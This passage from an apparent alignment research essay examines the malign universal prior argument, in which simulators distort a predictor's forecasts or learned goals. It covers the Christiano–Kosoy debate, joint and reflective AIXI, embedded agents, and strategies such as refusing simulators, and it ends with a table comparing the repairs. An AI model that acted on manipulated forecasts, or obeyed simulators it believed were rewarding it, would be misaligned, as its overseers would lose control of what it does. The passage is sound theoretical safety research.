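Christiano thought bridge rules were only one of the prior's predictable faults. Others include its lack of influence weighting, its arbitrary choice of programming language, and its failure to use mathematical facts that simulators would have learned as they evolved. He doubted that any prior we write down would match our real beliefs closely enough. Kosoy replied that the match only has to be good, as it is between any two reasonable universal machines. She expected infra-Bayesian methods to solve most of the philosophical problems, though she admitted some details were unfinished.

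The ledger's figures are invented, but they support Kosoy, because influence weighting saves the simulators 30 bits and the true hypothesis is now 270 bits shorter. Taylor's objection doesn't depend on these figures. If most agents with our observations are in zoos, a predictor that correctly treats itself as part of the world will conclude that it is probably in a zoo.

Other researchers have tried to make AIXI part of its world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) analyses the most obvious way to do this. Its "joint AIXI" applies M to the whole history of actions and percepts, so it predicts its own actions too.

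This can go wrong in a simple environment that returns each action as the next percept. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the percepts tends to zero, whereas the original AIXI's probability never falls below a fixed positive number. Any such action sequence must be uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. If M is first normalised so that its probabilities sum to one, joint AIXI eventually predicts every deterministic computable environment correctly, whatever the actions.

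They prefer reflective AIXI, which uses reflective oracles to include agents like itself among its hypotheses. A computer can approximate it with a series of estimates that eventually settles, but the theory still ignores limits on computing power.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the same oracles for groups of agents. Each agent holds beliefs about entire universes, including its own behaviour, and predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. If the true universe has positive prior weight, these predictions converge to the truth without requiring ergodicity or stationarity. The agents also treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents. For example, an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself can cooperate, because it expects the copy to make the same choice.

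These results improve the theory of agents that predict one another, but they do not remove malign hypotheses. The prior still favours simple universes, some of which may contain simulators. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis still has to produce one particular agent's history, so it has to specify which agent. Reflective oracles might even help the simulators reason about the predictor. As with M, convergence does not determine when the errors occur.

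### Giving simulators no reason to act

Simulating an agent's world takes computing power, and simulators gain from it only if it changes what the agent does. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* suggested that an agent could exploit this by never doing what simulators want. Suppose a simulation uses 1 unit of resources and gains the simulators 100 if the agent obeys. Simulators would then simulate only agents that obey, so an agent known to refuse could conclude that it probably isn't in such a simulation.

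This reasoning relies on logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if the agent's decision procedure gave a different answer. The participant admitted that nobody has a full formal definition of them. An agent that considers only the causal effects of its actions isn't protected, because if it believes that 99.9% of its copies are in simulations that reward obedience, obeying has the highest expected reward.

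An opponent replied that any agent still needs a prior. To work out that simulators would respond to its policy, the agent has to model its situation, and that model comes from the prior it is trying to protect. Malign hypotheses don't look malign to the agent, which simply finds that most of its options seem to lead to disaster. It can't decide to ignore its beliefs on the grounds that they are meant to manipulate it, since that would be another belief from the same prior.

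I think the objection succeeds, at least for ordinary false forecasts. Refusing to obey could deter threats and bribes, but the crew in the storm example received neither. They got a wrong weather forecast and couldn't tell from it whom to refuse.

A commenter on Taylor's post proposed weighing each hypothesis by how much the agent's choices would achieve if it were true, as Matolcsi later did for the Oracle's advice on war. The agent's goals already determine what matters, so it doesn't need a separate measure of importance. But in the storm example, the malign hypothesis has a billion times as much weight, so for the repair to work, the real voyage would have to matter more than a billion times as much as the simulated one. The owners of a zoo could also make choices inside it matter more by giving its inhabitants real power over something the agent values.

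The agent also needs the right goals. If it learns them by watching a human teacher, simulators can distort them by distorting its predictions about the teacher. The commenter proposed that the agent learn only what the teacher is trying to achieve in periods when the plausible hypotheses agree about the teacher's behaviour. There should be such periods, since malign hypotheses that always disagreed with the true one would soon lose their weight. Taylor thought this was a decent approach for goals that are only a means to something else. It resembles the imitation learner's rule and likewise works only if the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones.

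### The repairs compared

| Repair | Premise it attacks | What it assumes | Does it cope with traps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting only on agreement | A predictor acts on a malign forecast when the malign hypothesis has most of the weight | The true hypothesis is on the list and not too far behind the malign ones; someone can answer questions safely | Yes, as far as the demonstrator avoids them and answers in time |
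| Kosoy's altered prior | Simulators save many bits on the bridge rule | Many easily run automata can find the real sensor; zoos don't dominate | Only if malign hypotheses have little weight before the first irreversible decision |
| Random choice of machine | Simulators can target users with a convenient machine | No simulators have a large advantage on most of the machines | No |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Hypotheses need bridge rules | Influence weighting and zoos give simulators only a small advantage; the restriction on goals is acceptable | Not by removing bridge rules alone |
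| Embedded universal agents | The predictor can't model itself or others like it | The true universe has positive weight; computing power is unlimited | No, because convergence doesn't limit when errors occur |
| Refusing simulators or weighing hypotheses by impact | Simulators gain by acting, or their hypotheses should guide decisions | The agent's prior lets it understand its situation; its goals are correct | No, if it can't recognise a false forecast |
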